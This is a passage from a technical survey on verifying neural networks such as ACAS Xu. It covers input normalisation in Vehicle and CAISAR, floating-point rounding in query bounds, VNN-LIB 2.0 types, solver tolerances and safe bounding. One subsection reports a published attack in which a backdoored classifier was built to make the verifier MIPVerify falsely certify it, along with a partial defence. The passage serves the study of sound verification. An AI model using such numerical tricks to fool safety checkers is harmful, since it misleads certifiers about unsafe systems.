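Researchers disagree about whether CAISAR closes the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing it, and Daggitt and colleagues include CAISAR among the tools whose specifications cannot in general contain normalisation. These judgements look out of date for linear normalisation. The release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) list explicit normalisation functions for the ACAS Xu example under version 2.0 (June 2024), and Alberti and colleagues used such functions in their runs.

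### What each method costs

The simplest alternative to both tools is to do the arithmetic in the property file, as DNNV's *Examples* does for property 3. This is adequate for a box, but for the car the user would also have to convert the output condition, which involves both sensor readings. Developers can instead add a normalisation layer to the network file themselves, or fold the constants into the first layer's weights.

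| Method | What the verifier receives | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in the property file | original network, normalised query | the user must convert every condition correctly, and counterexamples are in normalised units |
| Vehicle | original network, generated normalised query | only linear conversions that it can invert, and only Marabou runs automatically |
| CAISAR | generated network, query in physical units | slower runs, and some verifiers lack the necessary operations |
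| Layer or folded weights | modified network, query in physical units | developers must modify the file correctly, and folding hides the constants |

The choice also affects which network the proof is about. Daggitt and colleagues object to merging networks into a single file for verification, because the user then verifies one file and deploys another. The same objection applies to a network that CAISAR generates if the aircraft runs the original file with separate preprocessing code. Deploying the generated network avoids the problem, and the proof then covers the normalisation that runs, apart from rounding. This is probably the best arrangement for a new system that uses ordinary linear normalisation. Vehicle suits systems whose network files cannot change, or whose safety argument continues in a proof assistant.

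### What the user still has to trust

A compiler can convert a property correctly but with the wrong constants. The Vehicle tutorial seems to contain an example. It calculates each range from a list of minimum and maximum values, in which own speed runs from 0 to 1,200, so it divides own speed by 1,200. The published ACAS Xu files and DNNV use 1,100 instead. The tutorial reports a counterexample to property 3 with an own speed of 980 feet per second, which reached the network as 0.275. If the tutorial's networks are the standard ones, that input corresponds to 952.5 feet per second, which is outside property 3 because the property covers only speeds of 980 or more.

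The effect on property 1 would be worse. Own speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 would become 0.4125 to 0.4583, which correspond to 1,104 to 1,154 feet per second on the network's input scale. A proof would cover only the lowest sixth of the speeds in the requirement. The tutorial's comments also give the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, although the figures are in feet and feet per second. Vehicle cannot detect either mistake, because its types record the length of a vector but not its units.

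Even if the constants are correct, they describe the running system only if its preprocessing code uses the same ones. Vehicle's hashes cover only the specification, the networks and the datasets, so if an engineer changes a constant in the aircraft's software, every hash still matches and the saved proof still appears valid. Cordeiro and colleagues propose a long-term solution, a single language for both the machine-learning code and its specification. This would remove the duplication, but no such language exists yet.

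The compilers are also only partly verified. Daggitt and colleagues report Agda proofs that Vehicle's translation into verifier queries is sound, but they have not proved the export to Agda correct. For the optimised algorithm, they give an informal argument and leave a full formal proof to future work. Alberti and colleagues support CAISAR's translation with comparison runs instead of a proof. Users of either tool also depend on the verifier's answer being correct. Agda accepts Vehicle's record of Marabou's result without checking it, although Vehicle's developers hope to replace the record with a proof that Agda can check.

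Finally, the conversion relies on real-number algebra. Daggitt and colleagues argue that their algorithm is sound for any number type, including floating point, as long as the program that solves the equations is sound for that type. This condition is demanding because rearranging $z = (x-m)/s$ into $x = sz + m$ assumes that each $z$ comes from exactly one $x$. Near 1,000 feet, neighbouring float32 distances are about 0.00006 feet apart. Subtracting the mean of 19,791.091 rounds the results to values about 0.002 feet apart, so roughly 32 different distances produce the same normalised input.

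## Rounding in the bounds and in the normalisation step

Even with the right formula and constants, a converted property can leave out permitted inputs at the edge of its range. The query stores its bounds as rounded numbers, and the program on the aircraft rounds again when it normalises each measurement. These rounding errors are far too small for a speed sensor to detect, but a proof is supposed to cover every permitted input. A simple precaution ensures that it does.

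### An own speed of exactly 1,145 feet per second

Property 1 of ACAS Xu covers own speeds of at least 1,145 feet per second, so it covers 1,145 itself. With the constants that MathWorks lists, the program subtracts 650 and divides by 1,100. In float32 the subtraction gives exactly 495. The quotient should be 0.45, but no binary format can hold that number. Between 0.25 and 0.5, float32 numbers are $2^{-25}$ apart, and $0.45 \times 2^{25} = 15{,}099{,}494.4$, so the program gets

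$$\frac{15{,}099{,}494}{2^{25}} = 0.449999988079071044921875.$$

The query requires this input to be at least 0.45. A verifier that reads "0.45" as a float32 number rounds it to the input's value and so includes the input, while one that reads it as float64 or as an exact decimal excludes it. Both readings occur in practice. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can run in either 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

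The size of the discrepancy depends on the format of the running program:

| Format | Result of (1145 − 650)/1100 | Distance from 0.45 | In ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.449951171875 | $4.9\times10^{-5}$ below | 0.054 |
| float32 | 0.449999988… | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ below | 0.000013 |
| float64 | 0.45000000000000001110… | $1.1\times10^{-17}$ above | $1.2\times10^{-14}$ |

In float32, the verified property therefore starts about 4 micrometres per second too high. This excludes only one float32 speed, 1,145 itself, because the next one up normalises to 0.45000011. In effect, "at least 1,145" becomes "more than 1,145".

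The limit on the intruder's speed has the same problem. A speed of 60 normalises to −0.449999988, which is greater than the permitted maximum of −0.45. This excludes nine float32 speeds, from 60 down to about 59.99997, because subtracting 600 rounds all nine to −540.

A proof applies to the aircraft if every permitted physical input normalises to a vector in the query's input set, that is, if $e(P) \subseteq Z$. The running program computes a rounded conversion $\hat e$ instead of $e$, so the condition to check is $\hat e(P) \subseteq Z$, which fails in this example.

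The failure is usually harmless. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so if the clear-of-conflict score is well below its limit at an input value of 0.45, it is also below the limit at 0.449999988. But the engineer can't tell from an "unsat" answer how far below the limit the score was.

Equality constraints are more sensitive to rounding. Property 4, as MathWorks states it, fixes the intruder's relative heading at 0, which every format can store exactly. If a property instead fixed own speed at 1,145, the query would require $0.45 \le z_3 \le 0.45$. If the verifier reads these bounds as float64, they exclude every float32 number, so a proof would cover no input that a float32 network can receive.

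Rounding can also invalidate a counterexample. Suppose a verifier working in float64 finds a violation at an input bound of exactly 0.45, but the network file takes float32 inputs. Converting the counterexample to float32 moves it just outside the permitted set, and the 2026 competition required inputs to satisfy their constraints exactly.

### Which way published bounds round

A safe lower bound rounds down and a safe upper bound rounds up. The CAISAR tutorial prints the full decimal expansion of each float64 bound for properties 1 and 3, up to about 50 places, so readers can check each one. Each bound is a decimal with at most ten places, rounded to float64.

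| Bound | Exact normalised value | CAISAR's value | Direction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Property 1** | | | | |
| Distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft | 0.6 | 0.6 | outward | $1.3\times10^{-12}$ ft |
| Distance ≤ 60,760 ft | 0.679857768706… | 0.6798577687 | inward | $3.7\times10^{-7}$ ft |
| Both angles, ±π | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | exact | 0 |
| Own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s | 0.45 | 0.45 | inward | $1.2\times10^{-14}$ ft/s |
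| Intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s | −0.45 | −0.45 | inward | $1.3\times10^{-14}$ ft/s |
| Score ≤ 1,500 | 3.99112564586… | 3.9911256459 | too lenient | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| **Property 3** | | | | |
| Distance ≥ 1,500 ft | −0.303531156137… | −0.3035311561 | inward | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ ft |
| Distance ≤ 1,800 ft | −0.298552811934… | −0.2985528119 | outward | $2.1\times10^{-6}$ ft |
| Angle to intruder, ±0.06 rad | ±0.009549296585… | ±0.0095492966 | outward | $9.1\times10^{-11}$ rad |
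| Relative heading ≥ 3.10 rad | 0.493380323584… | 0.4933803236 | inward | $9.5\times10^{-11}$ rad |
| Own speed ≥ 980 ft/s | 0.3 | 0.3 | outward | $1.2\times10^{-14}$ ft/s |
| Intruder speed ≥ 960 ft/s | 0.3 | 0.3 | outward | $1.3\times10^{-14}$ ft/s |

(The remaining speed and heading limits normalise to exactly ±0.5.)

The rounding directions look accidental, because every long decimal in the table is what rounding to the nearest value at ten decimal places would give. That is the usual practice, but it is wrong for a bound. The direction can also change with the number of places. The far distance limit rounds to 0.679857769 at nine places, which is outward by about 0.00002 feet, but it rounds inward at ten.

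One version of the tutorial, on the code server of the software-analysis project Frama-C, uses the normalised values from the property files of the verifier Marabou and cites this as the reason for "the diverging values from the specification". So other tools may well use the same rounded numbers.

The effect on a running program is hard to guess from the table. An intruder at exactly 60,760 feet is outside CAISAR's bound if the program normalises in float64. In float32 the intruder is inside, because the stored mean is slightly too high and the subtraction rounds down, giving 0.679857731.

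Stating the query in physical units, with the conversion inside the network, removes the problem at 1,145, which every format in the table of formats stores exactly, but creates a new one at π. In a test file for CAISAR on Frama-C's server, the limit on each angle is the float64 value of π, 3.14159265358979311…, which is slightly below π. The float32 value, 3.14159274…, is slightly above π. Navigation software that works in float32 can therefore report an angle about 0.00000009 radians larger than the query permits when the intruder is directly behind.

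### Widening the query

The remedy is to make the input set slightly larger than necessary, which covers both the error in computing the bounds and the error in the running program.

Interval arithmetic that rounds outward after every operation accounts for the rounding errors in the bounds. The IEEE standard for interval arithmetic describes the results of a correct computation of this kind as mathematically proven, but warns that they depend on hardware and floating-point systems outside the standard's control.

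Let the physical interval be $[a, b]$. Enclose the mean in $[m^-, m^+]$ and the scale in $[s^-, s^+]$, because a decimal such as 19,791.091 has no exact binary form either. Write $\triangledown$ for rounding down and $\vartriangle$ for rounding up. If both numerators are positive, the safe bounds are

$$\ell = \triangledown\!\left(\frac{\triangledown(a - m^+)}{s^+}\right), \qquad h = \;\vartriangle\!\left(\frac{\vartriangle(b - m^-)}{s^-}\right).$$

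If the numerator is negative, $s^+$ and $s^-$ are swapped in that formula. The interval $[\ell, h]$ then contains $e(x)$ for every $x$ from $a$ to $b$.

The running program adds its own rounding. It stores the mean with an error of up to $u|m|$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff. Storing the scale, subtracting and dividing each add a relative error of up to $u$. Ignoring products of these tiny errors,

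$$|\hat e(x) - e(x)| \;\le\; 3u\,\frac{|x-m|}{s} + u\,\frac{|m|}{s}.$$

For float32 and the inputs of property 1, the right-hand side is never more than about $1.4\times10^{-7}$. Moving every bound outward by at least 0.000001 therefore leaves plenty of room, including for a verifier that reads the new decimals as float32:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.599999))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.679859))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.500001))
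(assert (<= X[1] 0.500001))
(assert (>= X[2] -0.500001))
(assert (<= X[2] 0.500001))
(assert (>= X[3] 0.449999))
(assert (<= X[3] 0.500001))
(assert (>= X[4] -0.500001))
(assert (<= X[4] -0.449999))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.9911))
```

The score threshold drops from 3.99112… to 3.9911. In physical units, the changes add less than an inch at each end of the distance range and about a thousandth of a foot per second to each speed range, and they lower the permitted score from 1,500 to 1,499.99. A proof of the wider query implies the original property for a float32 conversion, but it doesn't cover rounding in the network's own layers. A counterexample among the added inputs may not violate the original property. A program that normalises in float16 needs a margin more than a hundred times larger.

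An engineer can also get tighter bounds by running the aircraft's own conversion on the two ends of each interval and copying the results, $\hat e(a)$ and $\hat e(b)$, into the query with all their digits. Subtracting a constant, dividing by a positive constant and rounding to nearest can make two different numbers equal but never reverse their order, so every permitted input normalises to a value between these two results.

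This shortcut does not work for every conversion. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides $x$ by $1 + |x|$. SoftSign never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it sometimes does. Because $x$ appears twice in the formula, the numerator and the denominator round separately, and the function's values at the endpoints of an interval no longer bound all its values in between.

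### The same normalisation in three orders

With the endpoint method, the query also depends on the exact sequence of operations. Dividing is slower than multiplying, so a programmer or compiler may compute $1/1100$ once and multiply by it. Folding the normalisation into the first layer changes the sequence again, because the program then multiplies the raw speed by the stored weight and adds a stored bias. For a neuron that passes on the normalised own speed, the float32 results are as follows.

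| Method | 1,145 ft/s | 1,150 ft/s |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 650, then divide by 1,100 | 0.449999988 | 0.454545468 |
| Subtract 650, then multiply by stored 1/1,100 | 0.450000018 | 0.454545468 |
| Folded: multiply by stored 1/1,100, then subtract stored 650/1,100 | 0.449999988 | 0.454545438 |

Multiplying instead of dividing moves an own speed of 1,145 inside the bound of 0.45, even when the verifier reads the bound as float64. At 1,150, the folded version differs from the other two.

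Folding loses the most accuracy when an input's mean is large compared with its scale. Suppose a network takes temperatures near 300 kelvin, with a scale of 1 kelvin. Subtracting 300 first is exact for float32 readings close to 300. The folded neuron instead rounds a product of about 300, where float32 numbers are 0.00003 apart, and the subtraction that follows can't recover the lost digits. For ACAS Xu, the ratio of mean to scale is below 1 for every input, so folding loses little accuracy. The folded weights are still rounded, though, so a proof about either the original or the folded network does not automatically apply to the other.

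### NaN, ties and very small numbers

Widening the bounds does not help if the network outputs NaN. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a search for scores above the threshold of property 1 misses such an output.

In the extreme case, a network that always outputs NaN makes the query unsatisfiable, so the property "holds". The opposite property, that the score always exceeds 1,500, also "holds", because the search for a score of at most 1,500 fails too.

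If a corner pixel is black in every training image, its standard deviation is 0, and a normalisation layer that divides by it computes 0/0 for every new image in which that pixel is black. Many libraries prevent this by replacing a zero standard deviation with 1, but handwritten conversion code may not.

NaN can also go unnoticed in the running system. A ReLU written as "return $z$ if $z > 0$, otherwise return 0" turns NaN into 0. The chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score, which many programs find by starting with the first score and switching whenever a later one is lower. If all five scores are NaN, every comparison is false and the program keeps the first advisory, which for ACAS Xu is clear of conflict.

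The query needs an extra condition to catch this. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 has "and" and "or" but no "not", so a user can't simply negate "the score is at most the threshold". However, NaN is the only value that differs from itself, so the last line of the query can become:

```
(assert (or (> Y[0] 3.9911) (!= Y[0] Y[0])))
```

This only works if the verifier reasons about floating-point values. One that treats the network as a function on the real numbers will ignore the second half, because no real number differs from itself. A NaN among the input measurements fails every input bound, so no proof of this kind covers it, and the aircraft's software has to reject it before calling the network.

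Strict and non-strict inequalities cause similar trouble at ties. The CAISAR tutorial describes property 3 in two ways. Its text requires the clear-of-conflict score to be greater than or equal to at least one other score. Its specification file requires that this score not be minimal, where "minimal" means less than or equal to all the others. The two versions disagree in two situations:

| Network output | Version in the text | Version in the file |
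|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict ties with the lowest other score | holds | fails |
| All five scores are NaN | fails | holds |

The version in the file is the safe one for ties, because a program that keeps the first of two equal scores would advise "clear of conflict", which property 3 forbids. The version in the text is safer for NaN.

Exact ties are rare enough in real arithmetic that users often ignore them, but in float32 rounding alone can produce them. When a strict inequality isn't available, the safe choice is to write the violation with "greater than or equal to". A proof still holds, and the only drawback is a possible false alarm at exact equality.

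Results very close to zero can also depend on the machine. Some processors and compiler settings save time by replacing subnormal results, those smaller in magnitude than the smallest normal number, with zero. This is called flush-to-zero. For example, if two float32 scores are $1.5 \times 2^{-126}$ and $2^{-126}$, comparing them directly shows that the first is larger. Their difference, $2^{-127}$, is subnormal, so a program that subtracts the scores and compares the result with zero reports a tie under flush-to-zero. Many verification setups add a layer to the network that does this subtraction.

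For property 1 this hardly matters. The speeds and the distance can't produce a subnormal normalised value, since subtracting the mean gives either zero or a number far above the subnormal range. An angle could produce one only if it were smaller than about $10^{-37}$ radians.

### Number types in VNN-LIB

A verification query should specify whether "0.45" means a float32 number, a float64 number or an exact decimal, but queries in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB did not. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) describe the format in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* as an ONNX file accompanied by constraints in the style of SMT-LIB, the standard language of SMT solvers. Their example treats a cruise-control network with three inputs as a function on real numbers. They note that ONNX supports several data types, but their rules for writing a property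 do not specify which type its numbers have. Two verifiers could therefore interpret the bound on the vehicle's own speed differently while both complying with the standard.

Version 2.0 came out on 14 December 2025, as announced by Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. Each network declaration now gives a type for every input and output. For a float32 version of ACAS Xu, the declaration would be:

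```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [5]))
```

The standard requires both sides of a comparison to have the same type. It doesn't convert types automatically, even from float16 to float32, although that conversion would be exact. A comparison between two constants has no type and is an error.

Roy and colleagues leave the meaning of the numbers and operations to what they call a network theory, a list of everything a model format must define for a query about its models to make sense. The theory determines which decimals are valid constants of a given type, what they stand for, and how comparisons and arithmetic behave. The verifier reads the applicable ONNX version from the network file, so a new ONNX release does not require a new version of VNN-LIB.

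With the declaration above, 0.45 is most naturally read as the nearest float32 number, and the bound would then include an own speed of 1,145. A user can remove any doubt by writing out all 24 decimal places of the float32 value. The grammar accepts only plain decimals, not exponents or hexadecimal notation.

The definitions are consistent, since Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda and published the code as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). The weak point is ONNX, which has no formal semantics. A working group has been developing a semantics for part of the format since 2024, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date. It is therefore clear which numbers a float32 query refers to, but the exact function that the network computes on them is still partly undefined.

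The type `real` lets a verifier ignore rounding. It applies regardless of the types in the ONNX file, and a query that uses it must use it throughout. Anyone who writes such a query accepts that the result may be unsound for the running program. Roy and colleagues chose to make this assumption visible and allow a gradual move to floating-point queries, rather than declare verifiers that ignore rounding non-compliant, which would have excluded many existing tools. For property 1, `real` makes 0.45 an exact decimal, so an own speed of 1,145 in float32 is again outside the query, and the query's author should widen the bounds.

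Adoption of VNNLIB 2.0 had begun by 2026, but its extent is unclear. Daggitt (2025) hoped in the July *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* that the community might adopt the new version in time for the 2026 competition. The December announcement offered ready-made parsers for C++ and Python and a team of students to help upgrade existing solvers. The VNN-COMP website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists versions 1.0 and 2.0 as benchmark formats for a workshop in January 2026. Roy and colleagues report that the teams behind several unnamed leading solvers have committed to version 2.0, and that the 2026 competition would include benchmarks written in it.

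The VNN-LIB project has also set up a database that installs each registered solver and records its self-reported features. The public description of the database gives no list or number of solvers. A solver can accept the new syntax and still handle only `real` queries, so the number of solvers alone would not show how many can answer a `float32` query soundly. That second figure is the one that matters for the rounding problems in this section, and nobody appears to have published it.

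## Rounding inside the verifier

Widening the bounds of property 1 makes the query cover every encounter it should, but the verifier still needs many floating-point operations to answer it. If one of them rounds a bound the wrong way, the verifier can discard a region that contains a violation and report "unsat". That result is wrong even for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic, so the error can occur even if the deployed program never rounds anything.

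### A false proof in a small layer

The problem is easiest to see on an imaginary computer that stores only three significant decimal digits. Suppose a verifier on this computer has to bound a layer of two neurons,

$$z_1 = 1.17x_1 - 0.456x_2 - 0.659, \qquad z_2 = 0.321x_1 + 0.654x_2 - 0.2,$$

for $0.211 \le x_1 \le 0.613$ and $0.127 \le x_2 \le 0.719$.

The largest value of $z_1$ is $0.71721 - 0.057912 - 0.659 = 0.000298$, at the largest $x_1$ and the smallest $x_2$. If the verifier rounds to nearest, the two products become 0.717 and 0.0579. Their difference, 0.6591, becomes 0.659, so the upper bound on $z_1$ is exactly 0. The verifier therefore treats the first neuron as never active and deletes it. If the network's output $y$ is 1,000 times this neuron's value, $y$ can reach 0.298, but the verifier wrongly certifies that $y \le 0.1$.

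Interval propagation with outward rounding prevents this. For the upper bound, the verifier rounds every result up, so the products become 0.718 and −0.0579, their sum becomes 0.661, and the bound is 0.002. For a lower bound it rounds every result down.

| Bound | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, $z_1$ | −0.739994 | −0.740 | −0.741 |
| Upper, $z_1$ | 0.000298 | 0 | 0.002 |
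| Lower, $z_2$ | −0.049211 | −0.049 | −0.050 |
| Upper, $z_2$ | 0.466999 | 0.467 | 0.468 |

Rounding to nearest makes two of the four bounds too tight, but the bounds rounded outward are all safe. The ReLU adds no error because it only compares a number with zero. The next layer receives the intervals from 0 to 0.002 and from 0 to 0.468. The upper bound on $y$ is now 2, so the verifier can no longer prove $y \le 0.1$ and has to split the input region or answer "unknown".

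Float64 errors are tens of trillions of times smaller than these. Most are harmless, but one can still move a bound across a threshold if the two are almost equal, and later layers can magnify a small error, as the factor of 1,000 did here.

### Tolerances in linear and mixed-integer solvers

Many verifiers pass part of the work to a general-purpose solver for linear or mixed-integer programs. Six of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner and the runner-up, can use the commercial solver Gurobi, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. Such solvers are designed to accept small constraint violations, because rounding would otherwise make them reject correct solutions.

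Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* defines three tolerances. The feasibility tolerance, $10^{-6}$ by default, is how much a solution may violate a constraint or a variable's bound. The optimality tolerance, also $10^{-6}$, applies to the constraints of the dual problem, which the solver uses to prove that no better solution exists. The integrality tolerance, $10^{-5}$, is how far a variable may be from a whole number and still count as one. The open-source solver HiGHS uses $10^{-7}$ for the first two, according to its *List of options*.

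These limits are absolute, so their physical meaning depends on the units of the query. In the normalised version of property 1, a feasibility tolerance of $10^{-6}$ has these effects:

| Quantity | $10^{-6}$ in physical units |
|---|---|
| Distance | 0.06 ft |
| Either angle | 0.0000063 rad |
| Own speed | 0.0011 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 0.0012 ft/s |
| Score | 0.00037 |

The solver may therefore accept an intruder about three-quarters of an inch too close. If the query uses feet instead, the same setting allows an error of a millionth of a foot.

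The integrality tolerance affects the ReLU encoding, in which a binary variable $a$ switches a neuron on or off. If the neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 2.5, the encoding includes the constraint $y \le 2.5a$ on its output $y$, so $a = 0$ should force $y$ to be 0. But the solver may accept $a = 0.00001$, which allows $y$ to reach 0.000025. The error grows with the neuron's upper bound. In Gurobi's example, $x \le 10^6 y$, $x$ can reach 9.999 when the binary variable $y$ should be 0. Tight bounds on each neuron reduce both this error and the running time.

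Both of these tolerances allow extra solutions, so their direct effect is a false alarm, which the verifier can usually catch by running the network on the proposed counterexample. False proofs occur when the solver discards a subproblem that has a solution. Tightening the tolerances is not a reliable fix. AIMMS's *Feasibility*, a page on Gurobi's settings in the AIMMS modelling software, warns that a tolerance set too low can make the solver wrongly conclude that a problem is infeasible.

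Gurobi's documentation gives an example of such a failure. It takes a problem with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, whose optimal value is about −4,497, and multiplies the variables by random factors. This only changes the units, so the optimal value should stay the same. The solver finds the same optimum with factors of up to 1,000 and up to 10 million, but in the second case it needs 16,200 iterations instead of 1,022 and warns about the quality of its solution. With factors of up to 100 million, it stops after 488 iterations and reports that the problem is "infeasible or unbounded". A verifier whose variables all have finite bounds could rule out "unbounded" and take this message as a proof.

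The ranges of ACAS Xu's raw inputs differ by a factor of only about 10,000, so nothing this extreme should happen to property 1. Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

Solvers can fail even when the numbers are not badly scaled. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, gave an example with small integer coefficients and a small integer solution on which many of the leading solvers of the time failed. Gurobi states in an older manual that it cannot give a mathematical proof that its answer to a mixed-integer problem is optimal. This hardly matters for scheduling deliveries, but a verifier needs that proof.

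### A complete verifier that certified the wrong network

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause such an error on purpose. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which is complete and sound in exact arithmetic. They added a hidden behaviour to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that a slight change to an image makes the network give the wrong digit.

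MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had a nearby image that the network misclassified, the same figure as for the original network, but the correct figure was 100%. MIPVerify also gave wrong results for all 8,500 tested variants of a simpler network, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

The violations existed in exact arithmetic too, so the verifier was wrong even about the idealised network. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network like this. But a supplier who wants an unsafe product certified has a reason to build such a network, so a certification authority that relies on a floating-point verifier cannot assume that rounding errors are random.

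Zombori and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly changes every weight by a tiny proportion before verification. Changes of one part in a billion left the network's accuracy at 98.11%. The hidden behaviour disappeared in about half of the altered copies. In a copy that kept it, MIPVerify now detected the problem for 98.3% of the test images. Approving the altered copy instead of the original would cover both cases. But Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to be possible, and this defence is not guaranteed to stop them.

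### Rounding terms in DeepZ and DeepPoly

The bound-propagation methods DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) track dependencies between neurons that plain intervals do not capture, and still account for floating-point rounding.

DeepZ encloses the neurons' values in a zonotope. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise variables, each of which lies between −1 and 1. In the small layer above, the inputs become

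$$x_1 = 0.412 + 0.201e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.423 + 0.296e_2.$$

Substituting these into the first neuron gives $z_1 = -0.369848 + 0.23517e_1 - 0.134976e_2$. On the three-digit computer this becomes

$$-0.370 + 0.235e_1 - 0.135e_2,$$

whose maximum is exactly 0, so a careless tool would again delete the neuron. The calculation contains four products and two additions, and each result is wrong by at most 0.0005. Adding a new noise term $0.003e_3$ therefore covers every possible combination of errors. The upper bound rises to 0.003, which is safely above the true maximum of 0.000298.

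DeepPoly, like CROWN, carries linear bounds back from the output to the input. Each step multiplies coefficients, which introduces rounding. If the next layer multiplies $z_1$ by 2.34, the coefficient of $x_1$ should be $1.17 \times 2.34 = 2.7378$. DeepPoly stores such a coefficient as a narrow interval, here from 2.73 to 2.74. When it calculates an upper bound, it uses 2.74 if $x_1$ is positive and 2.73 if $x_1$ is negative.

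These allowances accumulate from layer to layer and can exceed the margin the tool is trying to prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a GPU version of DeepPoly lost most of its float32 certificates this way on most of the networks tested. Tools usually add a mixed-integer solver to settle the cases that bound propagation leaves open, and the solver brings back the tolerances.

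### Safe bounds from an approximate solution

A verifier can use a fast, unreliable solver and still get a reliable bound. Consider a typical subproblem, in which the verifier minimises a margin over a region described by linear constraints:

$$\min\; c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax \ge b,\quad l \le x \le u.$$

Here $x$ contains the inputs and the neurons' values. If the minimum is positive, the region contains no violation and the verifier can discard it. Along with a solution, the solver returns a dual vector $y$ with one non-negative weight for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding them up gives $y^\top A x \ge y^\top b$. So for every permitted $x$,

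$$c^\top x = y^\top A x + (c - A^\top y)^\top x \;\ge\; y^\top b + \min_{l \le x \le u}\,(c - A^\top y)^\top x.$$

The last term is easy to calculate because each variable can be set separately to whichever of its two bounds gives the smaller product. The inequality holds for every $y \ge 0$, however the solver found $y$, so a bad $y$ only makes the bound weaker.

The program still has to control its own rounding:

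1. Replace any negative entry of $y$ with 0.
2. Compute $r = c - A^\top y$ with outward rounding, so that each entry is an interval containing the exact value.
3. For each variable, find the smallest possible product of $r_j$ and $x_j$, and round it down.
4. Add these products to $y^\top b$, rounding down each time.

The network that adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ shows why the correction matters. For $x$ between −1 and 1, its output is $|x|$, with a maximum of 1. With $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the linear bounds from the first section are $v_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $v_2 \le (1-x)/2$. To find an upper bound on the output, the solver minimises $-v_1 - v_2$, and the exact dual vector is (1, 1).

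Suppose the solver returns (0.998, 0.999) instead. Then $y^\top b = -0.9985$. A verifier that used this figure as its bound would wrongly report that the output never exceeds 0.9985. The remainder $r$ is 0.0005 for $x$, −0.002 for $v_1$ and −0.001 for $v_2$. Over the permitted ranges, the smallest total is $-0.0005 - 0.002 - 0.001 = -0.0035$. The safe bound is therefore −1.002, so the output is at most 1.002.

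The formula also shows that a small tolerance can cause a much larger error in the bound. If a subproblem has 300 variables that range from 0 to 100, and the dual vector is off by $10^{-6}$ for each of them, the uncorrected bound could be wrong by $300 \times 100 \times 10^{-6} = 0.03$. On ACAS Xu's scale that is about 11 points of score, while the tolerance itself converts to only 0.00037 points.

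The same method can prove that a subproblem has no solution. Setting $c = 0$ makes the objective 0 everywhere, so if the safe lower bound is positive, no permitted $x$ exists.

Neumaier and Shcherbina showed that directed rounding before and after each linear program is enough to avoid losing solutions, if every variable has rigorous bounds of reasonable size. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) calls the method "very fast", since it needs no exact arithmetic. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) points out that the safe bound becomes minus infinity if a variable that the correction needs has an infinite bound. The solver then has to adjust the dual vector in another way or solve the linear program exactly. The 2021 paper describes both options.

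Infinite bounds should rarely be a problem for neural networks, because the inputs have finite bounds and interval propagation with outward rounding gives finite bounds for every neuron.

### Exact solvers

Safe bounds protect only one of the many decisions a mixed-integer solver makes. For example, the solver also tightens variable bounds by adding up the largest values that a constraint's terms can take. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) does this in float64 and rounds up whenever a bound changes, so the stored total is never below the true one. Adding this and a safe way of learning from discarded subproblems improved an exact solver's performance by 23% on a standard collection of problems.

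*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes an exact mode of SCIP, a general-purpose solver, that includes these techniques. To make sure that its solutions are also exact, SCIP takes an approximate solution, rounds and fixes the whole-number variables, then solves for the remaining variables with an exact linear solver. A verifier could use the same procedure to turn an approximate counterexample into one that satisfies every constraint exactly.

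No tool description in the 2026 competition report mentions an exact mixed-integer solver. Speed is probably the main reason, since the competition limits the time per query and gives no extra points for sound arithmetic.

Some verifiers avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. Tobler and colleagues built and formally verified a certifier of this kind. As Murray describes it, the certifier calculates a constant $L$ that limits how quickly the margin can change as the input changes. An input is robust within distance $\epsilon$ if every margin is greater than $L\epsilon$.

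The constant $L$ depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. No program can calculate this norm exactly in general, so the certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. The estimate must not fall below the true norm, because that would make $L$ too small and could produce a false certificate.

Each step of Gram iteration multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, which roughly doubles the number of digits in every entry. Without any intermediate rounding, ten steps would make the numbers about a thousand times as long. Murray calls the exact version prohibitively slow for large networks and replaces it with a float64 version that keeps track of its rounding error. Murray proved that the result never falls below the true norm, and measured it as orders of magnitude faster. So exact arithmetic wasn't necessary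 for a sound certifier, only a reliable limit on the error. (Neither version of the norm calculation accounts for rounding in the deployed network, which needs a separate allowance.)

### Proofs that another program can check

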